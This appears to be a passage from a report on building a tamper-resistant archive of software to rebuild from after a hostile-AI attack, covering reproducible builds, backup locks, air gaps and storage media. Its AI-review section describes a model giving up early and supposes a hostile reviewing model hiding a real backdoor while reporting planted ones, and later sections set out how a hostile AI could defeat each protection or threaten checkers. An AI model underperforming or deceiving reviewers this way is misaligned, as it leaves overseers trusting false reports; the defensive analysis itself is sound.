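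Ordinary builds of the same source code often differ for harmless reasons. A compiler may put the current date into the program, or list files in whatever order the disk returns them. Programmers remove these differences one by one, for instance by giving the build a fixed date or sorting the files first.

Most free software now comes out identical when it is rebuilt. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* found in 2025 that between 69% and 91% of the packages in each old version of the Nix collection did so, and that the share had generally risen. Build dates caused about 15% of the failures. *Lila* (2026) puts the current figure for Nix above 90%. Debian's own tests have also shown rates above 90% for some years, at least for the versions it was preparing to release.

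If 9% of the packages on a 300-package office server did not match, somebody would have to examine 27 packages and decide whether their differences were harmless. Many differences are just dates, which a comparison program can show in seconds. An attacker would prefer to hide in a package that never matches, so an archivist should choose a reproducible alternative where one exists.

These rates also come partly from tests in which the same people build a package twice and compare the results. Such tests show that a package can be reproduced, but not that the copy on Debian's servers matches what the source code produces. For an archive, independent builders have to rebuild each package and compare the result with the exact file that goes into the vault.

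### What every builder may have in common

Rebuilding cannot expose a backdoor in the published source, such as the one in XZ Utils, because all the results match.

Comparing builds also fails if every builder uses the same compromised compiler, because their builds can match while all containing the same malicious code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described such a compiler in a 1984 lecture. It added a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program, and whenever it compiled a new compiler, it added the code that did both of these things. Thompson could then delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source code, and every later version built with the compromised compiler would still contain the malicious code.

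David A. Wheeler developed a test for this called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second, unrelated compiler. To test compiler A, people compile its source code with compiler B, which produces a new version of A. This version works like A but has different machine instructions because B made it. They then use it to compile A's source again. If A has not been tampered with and its builds are reproducible, the result should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's trick, the result will differ, unless B contains the same trick.

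The ladder of dated copies could supply a good compiler B. A different company's compiler from 2005, running on a computer of the same age, is very unlikely to contain a trick aimed at a compiler from 2026. It may be too old to compile the newer source directly, so people might have to work forward through several versions.

### The computers that do the checking

An intruder in the archivist's computer could defeat every check described so far. The computer could write a malicious file to the disc and display the hash of the good one. If the archivist used no other computer, nobody would notice.

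The work should therefore use at least two computers with little in common, such as a new PC running Linux and an old Mac with a different type of processor. One person downloads the files on a machine used for nothing else, hashes them, and writes them to a disc. A second person puts the disc into the other machine, which has never been on a network, and hashes the files with a program by a different author. The two people then compare the hashes by reading them aloud. A competent programmer can write a SHA-256 program in a day from the published description.

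This costs little time, since a computer can hash the whole Debian collection in less than a day.

At least one of the machines should be older than any capable AI and boot from a disc that is just as old. If an AI had already altered most current computers by the capture date, this machine would be the most likely to show a different hash, and that mismatch would be among the most useful things an archivist could find.

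### Reading the source code

Only inspection can find a malicious change that is in the source itself, and there is far too much source for people to read. Debian 13 contains about 1.46 billion lines, according to its release announcement. A careful reader covering 200 lines an hour for 1,600 hours a year would need over 4,500 years to read them all. People could reasonably read the small programs at the start of a rebuild, the scripts that control builds, and the changes between one copy and the next. Even then they may miss a backdoor that looks like an ordinary mistake.

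AI models can read all of it, and they find real flaws. But when a model reports that it found nothing, it may just have given up early. In Anthropic's work on the cipher AES, Claude did not seriously try at first because it believed that nobody could improve on the known attacks, and it reported that there was nothing easy to find. After a researcher repeatedly told it to keep looking for new ideas, it found an attack on a simplified version of AES that was at least 200 times faster than the previous best. During the search for the attack on HAWK, one of Claude's agents rejected the decisive idea as unworkable, but another agent got it to work.

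Checking a model's findings also takes time. Claude took about a week to discover the AES attack, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. If a model flagged 10,000 suspicious passages in Debian, people would need years to check them.

In the worst case, the reviewing model is hostile or somebody has tampered with it, and it deliberately ignores certain backdoors. Archivists can reduce this risk by using models from several companies and running them on disconnected machines. They can also plant backdoors of their own in the code before the review. If a model finds 18 of 20, it probably finds most backdoors of that kind. This test measures ability better than honesty, because a hostile model could report all 20 backdoors it recognizes as planted and leave out a real one.

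AI review is still worth doing. If a model finds a backdoor, it can point to the lines of code, and people can confirm the finding without trusting the model. A review that finds nothing should carry much less weight. The archive should record which models reviewed the code, when, and with what instructions.

### The record that goes with each item

In twenty years, someone may have to decide whether to install a program from the archive on a hospital's computers. A label marked "verified" would be little help. They need to know what people checked and what they left out. An entry for one compiler might look like this, with invented details:

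| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Item | GCC 10 compiler for ordinary PCs, from Debian as of 1 January 2022 |
| Capture | 12 December 2026, by two people at a university library |
| Routes | Debian's snapshot service, a Japanese university's copy from 2022, an installation disc from 2022 |
| Comparison | All three copies identical |
| Hashes | SHA-256 and SHA3-256, with the item's place in the hash tree |
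| Signatures | Debian's 4,096-bit RSA key, valid on 12 December 2026 |
| Rebuilding | Three builders in different countries, two exact matches, one difference in a date |
| Review | Build scripts read in full by one person, the rest read only by two AI models |
| Machines | A 2026 PC and a 2012 laptop, both disconnected |
| Known doubts | No test yet with a second compiler |

The details matter most when people discover a problem later. If they learn in 2031 that one of the three builders had an intruder in 2026, they can search the records for every item that depended on that builder. They would find that this compiler still has one exact match from a different builder, while another program may have none.

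The records should be part of the hash tree, so that nobody can change them later without being noticed. If someone finds a mistake, they should add a new dated record and leave the old one unchanged. The checkers' names are better kept on paper at the storage sites than in any online copy, because an AI that knew who they were could try to deceive or threaten them before the next capture.

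## Keeping backups out of an intruder's reach

Once people have checked a copy, they have to stop anyone from changing or destroying it. This includes intruders who already have administrator rights, which let them change any setting and delete any file on a system. Companies have a lot of experience with this because ransomware criminals try to destroy victims' backups so that paying seems like the only option.

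Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that in 2025 the company's investigators saw attackers map where a victim kept its backups, look up how it had encrypted them, and then delete them from cloud storage and local machines. Some attackers disconnected the backup system from the servers it was supposed to copy. Mandiant calls this "recovery denial", and Kutscher names Akira and Qilin among the criminal groups that do it. Mandiant gives no percentage, so it is unclear how common these attacks are. Cohesity's *REDLab Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) also concludes that ransomware groups treat backup systems as a primary target, but Cohesity sells backup software.

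### CloudNordic, which lost both of its backups

CloudNordic was a Danish company that ran websites, email and servers for other businesses. On 18 August 2023, attackers shut down all its systems and those of its sister company, AzeroCloud. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Danish hosting firms lose all customer data in ransomware attack*, the attack affected hundreds of companies, and the director did not expect to have any customers left.

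The attackers encrypted both of CloudNordic's backup systems. According to a company statement that the hosting news site LowEndBox published in translation, they had reached its administration systems, from which they could encrypt whole disks without logging in to any customer's machine. CloudNordic would not pay the ransom, and TechTarget reports that most customers lost everything they had stored there.

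The attack came while CloudNordic was moving servers between data centres. SiliconANGLE's *Hosting provider CloudNordic loses customer data in ransomware attack* (2023) reports that some of the machines were already infected before the move. CloudNordic said that nobody had been using the infection at the old site, and that the move then connected those machines to the internal network it used to manage all its servers. Until then, the infection had not reached the backups mostly because the infected machines were not wired to that network.

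Two backup systems protect data little better than one if the same administrator accounts control both. CloudNordic's customers would probably still have their data if the company had stored one copy on a tape removed from its drive, or under a lock that its own administrators could not remove.

### Locks that an administrator can lift, and locks that nobody can

Immutable storage prevents data from being changed or deleted for a set period. Its oldest form is the write-once disc. A drive writes data by permanently altering a layer inside the disc. The drive can later add marks that make the data unreadable, but it can't restore the layer and write something else. Write-once tape offers weaker protection because it is ordinary magnetic tape. A chip in the cartridge identifies it as write-once, and the drive's firmware blocks overwriting. A drive with altered firmware could overwrite the tape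 anyway.

Cloud companies offer a similar lock in software, called an object lock. The customer sets a date for each stored file, and the service blocks deletion until then. In Amazon's "governance" mode, an administrator with a special permission can lift the lock early. In its "compliance" mode, nobody can, including the account owner, who can only make the date later.

An intruder with administrator rights can probably give themselves the permission that overrides a governance lock, so the lock mainly prevents accidents. Hive Security's blog post *Ransomware backup strategy 2026* sensibly suggests logging in as an administrator and trying to delete a locked backup or shorten its lock. If either attempt works, an intruder with the same rights could do it too.

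Businesses have a good reason to prefer locks they can remove, because a business that locks the wrong 500 terabytes for ten years has to pay to store them that long. A recovery seed is much smaller and nobody should ever need to change it, so its custodians have little reason to accept a weaker, removable lock.

*Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes some compromises. A backup service can hide deleted data for a while before permanently deleting it, or delay every deletion and send a warning. It can also refuse all deletion requests from the customer's accounts unless somebody confirms them through a separate channel agreed beforehand. The NCSC points out that an attacker can defeat the first method by deleting everything if the owner doesn't notice before the recovery period ends. The delay fails in the same way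 if the warning never arrives.

### What even a permanent lock leaves open

A lock that expires on a set date depends on a clock. If an intruder sets a storage server's clock forward to 2060, every lock may appear to have expired. Some manufacturers therefore build in a second clock that administrators cannot change. In the cloud, the provider controls the clock, which protects customers from their own administrators but not from an intruder at the provider.

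The customer's account is another weak point. Amazon eventually deletes even compliance-locked data if the customer closes the account. An attacker can also leave the data intact but delete every login that gives access to it. The NCSC recommends keeping a separate way to get access, such as a passphrase that the customer stores on paper and reads to the provider over the phone.

Encrypted backups are useless without the key, so an intruder who deletes the key doesn't need to delete the data. The NCSC suggests printing the master key as text or a QR code and putting it in a safe. Most of a recovery seed is free software, which is not secret, so custodians can store it unencrypted and have no key to lose. They would need encryption only for confidential material, such as the settings of a power station.

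Attackers can also make good copies disappear without deleting anything themselves. If a system keeps only the last 30 backups, an intruder who triggers 30 corrupted backups in one evening pushes out every clean one. The NCSC advises keeping backups for a fixed time instead of keeping a fixed number. With a 30-day period, the same attack would take 30 days. An archive that never deletes old copies, as the ladder of dated copies requires, avoids the problem.

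A compliance lock still depends on the software that enforces it, the firmware of the disks under it, and the provider's staff. Anyone who can write directly to the disks can bypass the lock. Few ransomware groups could break into a large cloud provider, so the lock is good protection against them. A hostile AI that had spread through the world's computers would quite likely have reached the cloud providers too, since their processors would be useful to it. People might also have cut the power to those data centres to stop the AI, which would make even an intact copy unavailable when they needed it.

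### Air gaps, and things sold as air gaps

An air-gapped backup avoids these problems because it has no network connection. But some products that vendors call air-gapped are connected for an hour a day or even all the time.

An intruder can do nothing to a tape or disc on a shelf, because data can reach it only when a person puts it in a machine. While it is in the drive, the intruder can put malicious files on it and, if it is an ordinary tape, erase it. The NCSC's first rule for backups, as listed in NHS Digital's *Backups and Office 365 guidance*, is that one or more must be offline "at any given time". A company that swaps two backup disks every Friday breaks this rule if it plugs in the second before unplugging the first, because both are then online. An intruder who has watched for a few weeks will know when that happens.

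A vault with a scheduled link connects to the main network at set times, copies the new data and disconnects. If the link is open for one hour a night, the vault is offline about 96% of the time, but a backdoor can still get in during that hour. A 10-gigabit line can carry 4.5 terabytes in an hour, and a backdoor of a few megabytes would cross in a fraction of a second. An intruder can leave it among the files the vault is about to collect. If the link carries data both ways, the intruder can also use the hour to look for flaws in the vault's own software. Against criminals in a hurry, a scheduled link is still far better than a permanent connection, and staff don't have to carry data to the vault by hand.

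Logical separation means that the backup system stays connected but has its own accounts and network rules, which control what data can cross. An intruder who steals the right login or finds a flaw in the firewall could send anything across, including a command to delete the backups. Cohesity's *Sheltered Harbor Veritas Alta Recovery Vault accelerates cyber recovery* advertises a cloud vault with "virtual air-gapped isolation", which is a form of logical separation. It might well have saved CloudNordic's customers, but it lacks the physical disconnection that a recovery seed needs.

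### Every update is a way in

An offline archive that nobody updates is safe from new intrusions but gradually loses its value. If custodians add a copy every three months, they open the archive to new data 40 times in ten years. Suppose, for illustration, that each new copy has a 1% chance of hiding a compromise. The chance that at least one of the 40 copies is compromised is then about 33%.

Malicious software has crossed air gaps before. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and became public in 2010, could spread on USB sticks to computers with no internet connection. It used a flaw in how Windows displayed icons, so opening the stick's folder was enough to infect the computer.

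If custodians load a compromised copy onto a server that also holds the old copies, it may be able to alter all of them. Writing it to new discs and shelving those next to the old ones limits the damage to that one copy. Custodians should therefore never insert an old disc or tape into the machine that handles new data, even to check that it still works.

Another protection is a data diode, a link that can physically carry signals in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. No software can make the sensor transmit, so malware that gets in can't send stolen data out or report to its operator whether it has succeeded. The receiver can't report missing files either, so the sender has to transmit everything several times and the receiver has to check the hashes. A diode also doesn't inspect what it carries, so a hostile AI could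 still send in a program that needs no further instructions. A write-once disc that goes into the vault and never comes out also works as a diode and costs less.

Engineers who bring documents into sensitive networks often convert them to a simpler format first, which destroys most hidden code. This doesn't work for software, because converting a program would break it or at least change its hash, and then nobody could compare it with other copies.

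Custodians can quarantine each new copy, keeping it apart from the trusted copies for perhaps a year, and then check it again using whatever people have learned in the meantime. Even a three-month quarantine would have been long enough to catch the XZ backdoor. Against an AI that could wait longer than the quarantine, custodians would have to rely on their older copies.

The second check should include trying to use the copy. In Cohesity's laboratory tests, some backup jobs finished with a success status after saving files that ransomware had already encrypted. Cohesity considers this more dangerous than a failed job because nobody looks for the problem.

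### Golden images

A golden image is a prepared, approved copy of a complete system from which people install machines. It saves them from setting up each one by hand. CISA's *#StopRansomware Guide* (2023) advises organisations to keep up-to-date golden images of their critical systems, as well as offline backups. For a small office server, the work might go like this:

1. Install the operating system from an original disc on a blank machine with no network connection.
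2. Add the programs, settings and latest fixes from copies that people have already checked.
3. Remove passwords and secret keys, which would otherwise be the same on every machine.
4. Save the result as an image, install it on a second machine and test it.
5. Have a second person compare the image's files with the list of files that should be there, then hash and sign the image.
6. Write it to a write-once disc, together with the exact instructions for making it again.

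Companies usually renew their system images about once a month. The quick way is to start last month's image, install the new fixes and save the result. But a hidden change in one image then carries over into every later one, however carefully people check the fixes. Starting again from the original disc takes longer but avoids this.

Installing servers from a golden image does not help if the machine that builds the images is compromised, because that machine can add the same backdoor every time, as the SUNSPOT malware did to SolarWinds' software. If a company installs 500 servers from such an image, all 500 will have the backdoor. Administrators often look for tampering by comparing a suspicious server with its neighbours or with the golden image, but they would find no differences because all of them contain the same backdoor.

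Many companies build their images on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical computer. They run on a program called a hypervisor, which security tools often can't inspect. Mandiant reports that attackers have copied virtual machines' disks through the underlying storage, without logging in to the machines. Someone with that access could presumably alter an image while it was being built. Mandiant also found backdoors in hypervisors that survived the usual clean-up, so even a clean image would be unsafe on a compromised hypervisor.

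For a recovery seed, two teams should build each image on separate physical machines and compare the results file by file. This is tedious but realistic for perhaps a dozen images.

### What the rules require, and what American banks do

Official guidance increasingly recommends protecting the place where people restore backups, as well as the backups themselves. Mandiant recommends an isolated recovery environment, a separate set of machines on which staff can clean and check restored systems before reconnecting them. Otherwise, a restored server may be reinfected by the network it rejoins. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (2024) tells organisations to verify the integrity of backups before restoring from them.

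The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. *Article 12*, reproduced by Advisera, requires a firm that restores backups on its own systems to use systems "physically and logically segregated" from the source system. Firms must also test their backup and recovery procedures periodically.

In 2024 somebody asked the supervisors whether the article's "source system" was the one whose data the firm had backed up or the one that held the backup. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, noted in *DORA038* that the term has no definition. If it means only the working system, a firm could keep its backups and its recovery machines on the same network, and one intruder could reach both. The article also does not require an offline copy. DORA should make ordinary attacks much easier to survive, but a firm could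 comply fully and still leave all its backups and recovery machines within reach of a hostile AI.

American banks have a voluntary scheme called Sheltered Harbor. Grant Thornton's *Shelter from the worst case cyber scenario* explains that each participant copies its critical customer account data every night, converts it to a standard format, encrypts it and sends it to a vault separate from its own systems. The bank runs the vault itself or pays a provider to run it. According to the ABA Banking Journal, there is no central store, so no single break-in could reach every bank's data. ICBA, an association of community banks, says independent auditors check the controls every year.

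The vaults are designed to hold very little. According to the technology company WWT, the founders wanted to preserve public confidence, so they settled on two services: showing customers their balances and giving them cash. A bank needs many other systems to operate normally, but the scheme only has to last until the bank recovers or the authorities wind it up. Anyone choosing the contents of a recovery seed could follow the founders' example and keep the list short.

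New data enters the vault every night, and an intruder in the bank could alter it on the way, so Grant Thornton is too confident when it writes that attackers can't reach the vaulted data however effective their attack is. Some vaults are in the cloud. Elastio's *How to Build a Sheltered Harbor-Compliant Data Vault on AWS* describes one that uses Amazon's object lock and scans data before storing it, with a scanner that Elastio sells. The vaults contain account records but not the software for running a bank. After an attack on every bank and supplier at once, the records would be safe, but there might be no trusted machine to read them on.

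### The South Korean data-centre fire

A fire in South Korea in 2025 showed that recovery can be slow even when most backups survive. On the evening of 26 September, a lithium battery caught fire while workers were moving batteries out of a computer room at the government's main data centre in Daejeon. The government had copies of its data but few systems ready to use them. Because the fire was an accident, it isn't evidence of how well backups resist an attacker.

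All 709 government systems at the centre stopped, according to 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan from South Korea's national AI strategy committee. Staff had restored 693 of them by 14 November. They moved the other 16 to a centre in Daegu, finishing on 30 December, 95 days after the fire.

The fire destroyed only 96 systems. BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* reports that staff shut down the rest to protect them from the heat, and that 95 of the 96 had backups. But none of the 96 had a standby server at another site, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. An official at the centre told the committee that staff had to restore much of the data by hand and wait for new equipment.

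The exception was G-Drive, a shared drive on which officials kept their working files. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup. The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* quotes an official who described it as "large-capacity, low-performance storage". Its size was a poor reason not to copy it, since all of it would fit on 22 of the 40-terabyte cartridges that IBM now sells, although reading that much from slow storage might take weeks.

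State auditors reported in September 2026 that the centre's emergency manual had no target times for restoring systems of different importance, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026). Staff therefore began with the most badly damaged rooms. Of the 58 systems that should have come first, 12 took more than three weeks to restore. The auditors put the total damage at about 351 billion won, nearly six times the centre's own estimate. According to the headline of 김 (2026), *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*, the manuals were stored on PCs, which is a reason to keep printed copies.

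The auditors also found that the centre had not checked who was doing the work. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that the contractor had passed the job through another company to two unlicensed firms. Five months earlier, the centre had turned away fire inspectors because its server rooms were a security zone. Nobody meant any harm, but someone working for a hostile AI, knowingly or not, might have got in the same way as the unlicensed firms' workers.

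### How a hostile AI might get past each protection

Human attackers already use most of the methods that a hostile AI would need. In Mandiant's cases from 2025, attackers most often got in through software flaws (32%), followed by deceptive telephone calls (11%). Logins that require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, help less than one might hope. In a survey of ransomware victims cited in SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026), 97% of those whose attacks began with stolen credentials had such logins on at least some of their systems.

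Some criminals also turn up in person. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a group whose members walked into law offices, pretended to be IT staff and persuaded employees to let them use the computers. An AI would have to hire or deceive someone to do this, but it could phone thousands of people at once to find someone who agreed.

In the table, "seen" marks attacks that investigators or victims have described. Everything else is inference.

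| Protection | Stolen credentials | Software flaws | Deceived staff | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected backup without a lock | Seen, as at CloudNordic, where control of the administration systems was enough | Likely to work | Likely to work | Works once newer copies have replaced the clean ones |
| Lock that an administrator can lift | Likely to work | Likely to work | Likely to work | Works when the lock expires |
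| Lock that nobody can lift | Fails, unless the intruder can close the account | Possible, through the clock, the firmware or the provider's systems | Possible, at the provider | Works when the lock expires |
| Logically separate vault | Works with the vault's own logins | Likely to work | Likely to work | Works, by adding hidden changes to normal backups |
| Vault with a scheduled link | Possible while the link is open | Possible while the link is open | Possible, if staff open the link at the wrong time | Works, by adding hidden changes to the next transfer |
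| Write-once disc on a shelf | Fails | Fails until somebody inserts the disc | Possible, if somebody destroys or swaps the disc | Cannot change existing discs but may get into later ones |
| Signed golden image | Works with access to the build machine and the signing key | Possible, through the build machine or its hypervisor | Possible, if the second person approves without checking | Works if each image starts from the last one |

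## Choosing storage media and guarding the sites

A write-once disc on a shelf is safe from network attacks, but it will slowly decay, and someone could still walk in and smash it. The rate of decay depends on the storage medium chosen. Protection against sabotage depends on how many copies there are, where they are kept and who looks after them.

### What each medium costs and how long it lasts

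Price should matter less to the custodians of a recovery seed than it does to most archives. Bodoh's *Fiscal Year 2025 Archive Media Trade Study* (2025) compared media for the US Geological Survey, which keeps decades of satellite images. It priced an 18-terabyte cartridge of LTO-9, the ninth generation of the most common backup tape, at $90. Ten dated copies of the whole Debian collection, or 56 terabytes, would fit on four cartridges costing $360. At the average 2025 prices in Lauhoff and Shahidi's *Data Storage Trends* (2026), the same data would cost about $840 on hard disks and $3,800 on flash, the chips in memory sticks and solid-state drives.

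Demand from AI companies has since pushed prices up, according to Rosenthal's *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026). But even at several times these prices, the media would cost less than one guard's yearly salary.

In the table, the price for optical discs is a rough guess.

| Medium | Capacity of one unit | Price per terabyte | What experience suggests | What tests, standards or makers promise |
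|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic tape | 18 TB (LTO-9), up to 40 TB (LTO-10) | $5 | About 10 years, probably more | 30 years |
| Hard disk | Up to 40 TB | $15 | Owners replace working disks after six or seven years | Little for disks on a shelf |
| Flash | A few TB in an ordinary drive | $66 to $70 | The charge leaks away unless a machine rewrites the data regularly | One year without power for a worn-out consumer drive |
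| Archival optical disc | 100 GB | $100 or more | Some early recordable CDs failed within five years | 100 years or more |
| Photographic film | About 113 GB a reel | On request | Libraries have kept microfilm for decades | Close to 1,000 years |
| Laser-written glass | 2 to 4.8 TB | Not on sale | None yet | More than 10,000 years |

Bodoh rejects optical discs because they hold little, have no protective shell and have a shrinking market. Lauhoff and Shahidi, who work on tape at IBM, note that the last large optical system for archives went out of production in 2023. *Digital Preservation Storage Media Requirements* (Tadic, 2026) lists only hard disks, flash and two families of tape as storage that large organisations could buy in March 2026.

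These are good reasons not to put satellite images on discs. But a seed's most important few hundred gigabytes would fit on three or four discs, and a cheap drive that plugs into almost any computer can read them. Custodians who want discs should buy both the discs and the drives soon.

### Ageing tests and experience

To estimate a long lifetime, a laboratory heats samples to several high temperatures and measures how quickly each one decays. It then fits a line to the results and extends it to room temperature. This works if the same chemical reaction causes the damage at high temperatures and at room temperature. The estimate doesn't account for hazards absent from the test, such as mould, fumes or careless handling.

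Norner's *Data storage for the coming generations* (2022) reports that such tests on piqlFilm, the film used in the Arctic World Archive, indicate a life of close to 1,000 years at 21 °C and 50% humidity. Norner, a plastics laboratory, is not neutral because it helped Piql develop the film and its packaging. The paper also leaves out the measurements behind its conclusion. Piql began storing film on Svalbard in 2017, so the oldest film there has been stored for less than ten years.

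Recordable CDs show why it is risky to rely on promised lifetimes. Baker, Shah and colleagues (2006) write in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* that discs sold as lasting 75 to 100 years were often good for only two to five. They cite a Dutch computer magazine and a Slashdot post, so the figures are shaky. But Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003) also report problems with CDs in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS*. In a system they were testing at about 50 libraries, the CDs that held the software caused the vast majority of errors. Those CDs stored data in a dye that fades. Most write-once Blu-ray discs use a mineral layer instead, which should last longer, but the 100-gigabyte kind has existed only since 2010.

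The evidence for tape comes from its use at the Geological Survey's centre in South Dakota, which has used 15 kinds of tape since 1978. Every year, staff test whether they can still read a box of tapes from off-site storage. They also read at least a tenth of all old tapes before throwing them away. They copy everything to new tape after about five years. According to Bodoh, most tapes stay readable for longer than that, and the main reasons for copying are that old tapes take up too much space and old drives become hard to maintain.

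The drives are the weak point of a tape archive. An LTO-9 drive reads only LTO-8 and LTO-9 cartridges, and an LTO-10 drive reads only LTO-10 cartridges. Even perfectly preserved tapes are useless without a working, compatible drive, so custodians have to store drives with the tapes.

A seed that people might need in 50 years does not have to last 1,000, but a long-lived medium is more secure because it needs copying less often. This advantage matters more for a seed than for an ordinary archive. Copying the seed every five years passes all of it through a computer about ten times in half a century, and each time a compromised computer could alter the new copy. Custodians should therefore keep the originals for as long as anyone can read them, and check each new copy against the published hash.

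### Laser-written glass

Microsoft's Project Silica uses very short laser pulses to make tiny marks in hundreds of layers inside a glass plate. A microscope reads the marks. *Microsoft's Project Silica* (Rosenthal, 2026) discusses the results the team published in *Nature* in February 2026.

A plate of very pure glass, 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick, holds 4.84 terabytes. A plate of borosilicate, the cheaper glass used for oven dishes, holds 2.02 terabytes. Four laser beams together wrote 65.9 megabits a second into borosilicate. At that speed, filling one borosilicate plate would take almost three days, and writing the Debian collection would take about eight days.

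The team measured how the marks faded at 440 to 500 °C. Extrapolating from those measurements suggests the marks would last more than 10,000 years at 290 °C, and longer at room temperature. The estimate accounts only for heat, not for breakage or chemical corrosion.

*Project Silica* (Black, 2026) reports that Microsoft finished the research in 2025 and that the laser is the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product. Rosenthal admires the work but expects it to fail in the market, because the lasers will stay expensive unless many people buy them, and few people buy archival storage. This seems likely, but a recovery seed would need only a few plates, which a laboratory could write even without a market.

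Reading the plates is a bigger obstacle because it requires a special microscope and a machine-learning program to turn the microscope's images into data. People would need a trusted computer running that program before they could read anything. Glass would make a good extra copy for the distant future, but plans for the first months of a rebuild should not depend on it.

### Rewriting, magnets and electromagnetic pulses

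| Medium | What a compromised machine could do to it | Likely effect of an electromagnetic pulse | What people need to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic tape | Rewrite it, unless it is write-once tape and the drive's firmware is sound | Tape survives, drives may not | A drive of the right generation and a suitable connection |
| Hard disk | Rewrite the data and the disk's own firmware | The data may survive inside a dead disk | Almost any computer |
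| Flash | Rewrite the data and the firmware | The most doubtful, because the data is in the electronics | Almost any computer |
| Write-once optical disc | Spoil the data but not replace it | None on the disc | A cheap drive |
| Photographic film | Nothing, in a scanner that only takes pictures | None on the film | A scanner and decoding software, or only a magnifier for printed text |
| Laser-written glass | Nothing, because the reader has no writing laser | None on the glass | A special microscope and decoding software |

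A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that can destroy electronics over a wide area. A desperate government might set one off to stop AI. The pulse would probably not erase tapes on a shelf, although IASA's *Sources of stray magnetic fields*, written for sound archivists, warns that it may erase magnetic media. The usual estimate of the pulse's peak electric field is about 50,000 volts per metre. Dividing by the speed of light gives a magnetic field of about 0.00017 tesla, roughly three times the Earth's. Erasing a modern tape takes a few tenths of a tesla, over 1,000 times as much.

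The drives and computers are in more danger, especially if they are plugged into long cables that pick up the pulse. Custodians should keep spare drives unplugged in closed metal boxes.

An attacker would have to get close to magnetic tapes to erase them with a magnet. *Erasing Myths About Magnetic Media* (Geller, 1976) considers whether someone outside a tape vault could erase its contents with a huge battery-powered electromagnet. In a test at a scrapyard, a large lifting magnet 41 centimetres from recorded tapes erased nothing. An intruder inside the vault could erase the tapes with a degausser, a machine made for erasing tapes and disks. But degaussers do not work on optical discs or flash, according to NSA guidance, so the intruder would need a second method if the vault held both tapes and discs.

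### Faults that nobody notices

Baker and colleagues divide faults into visible and hidden ones. The owner notices a visible fault at once, for example when a disk stops spinning. A hidden fault, such as a few faded bits, goes unnoticed until somebody reads the file. Successful tampering can stay hidden in the same way.

An archive with two copies loses data if the second copy fails before anyone has repaired the first. After a hidden fault, this dangerous period includes all the time until somebody finds the fault. If hidden faults are the commoner kind and the copies fail independently, the average time until data is lost is roughly

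M² ÷ (D + R)

where M is the average time before a copy develops a hidden fault, D is the average time until someone finds it, and R is the time needed to repair it.

Baker and colleagues considered a hard disk that develops a hidden fault every 32 years on average. They estimated that a pair of copies that nobody checks would last about 32 years, with a 79% chance of losing data within 50 years. If a program checks both copies three times a year, a fault stays hidden for two months on average, and the pair lasts about 6,100 years on average. The chance of loss within 50 years falls to 0.8%. With one check a year, which is more realistic for a locked vault, the pair lasts about 2,000 years and the chance of loss within 50 years is 2.4%.

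The formula assumes that checking does no harm, but Baker and colleagues point out that checking offline copies does, because people mislay tapes and drives wear them out. They also warn that an insider's tampering may go unnoticed for longer in an offline store. For both reasons, they preferred disks that stay connected. But they were thinking of photo-sharing sites and web archives, whose users expect quick access. A hostile AI could reach a connected copy, which is a much greater danger to a seed than careless handling.

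Custodians can limit handling by reading a random sample of the discs. If 5% of the discs had gone bad, a sample of 20 would have a 64% chance of including at least one bad disc, and a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance.

### Faults that strike every copy

Suppose three sites hold one copy each, and each site has a 1% chance of losing its copy in any year. Custodians check once a year and replace any missing copies. If the losses are independent, the chance that all three sites lose their copies in the same year is one in a million, or about 0.005% over 50 years. If nobody replaced missing copies during those 50 years, the chance of losing all three would be about 6%.

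A shared cause, such as a defect in a batch of discs that all the sites bought, could destroy all three copies together. If the chance of that were one in a thousand each year, the yearly chance of total loss would rise to about 1,001 in a million, almost all of it from the shared cause. A fourth copy from the same batch would make almost no difference. But if one of the three copies were on a different medium that the shared cause couldn't affect, the chance would fall to about 11 in a million.

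These probabilities are invented, but shared causes are common in practice. Baker and colleagues cite a six-month study of 368 disks at Berkeley in which a single power cut accounted for 22% of all machine restarts. They also describe a New York data centre destroyed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its work switched correctly to a second centre across the river, but staff could not get there through the chaos, and the second centre eventually stopped too.

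### How LOCKSS libraries repair their copies

LOCKSS, short for Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe, is a system that Stanford University developed for preserving online journals. Each library keeps its own copy on an inexpensive computer, and the computers check one another by voting. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* and Maniatis and colleagues describe the process, which works roughly like this:

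1. About every three months, a library's computer picks a random sample of other members, typically 20, and sends them a new random number.
2. Each voter computes a hash of the random number and its own copy of the journal together. Because the number is new, a voter cannot send an old answer after its copy has changed.
3. The first computer checks the votes against its own copy. If no more than three disagree, it does nothing until the next vote.
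4. If no more than three agree, it assumes that its own copy is bad, fetches a replacement from a member that disagreed, and counts again.
5. Any result in between raises an alarm, and librarians investigate.

Members also have to prove that they have used computing time on each vote, so inventing thousands of false members would take a lot of it. An attacker can't hurry the process either, because each library decides for itself when to call a vote.

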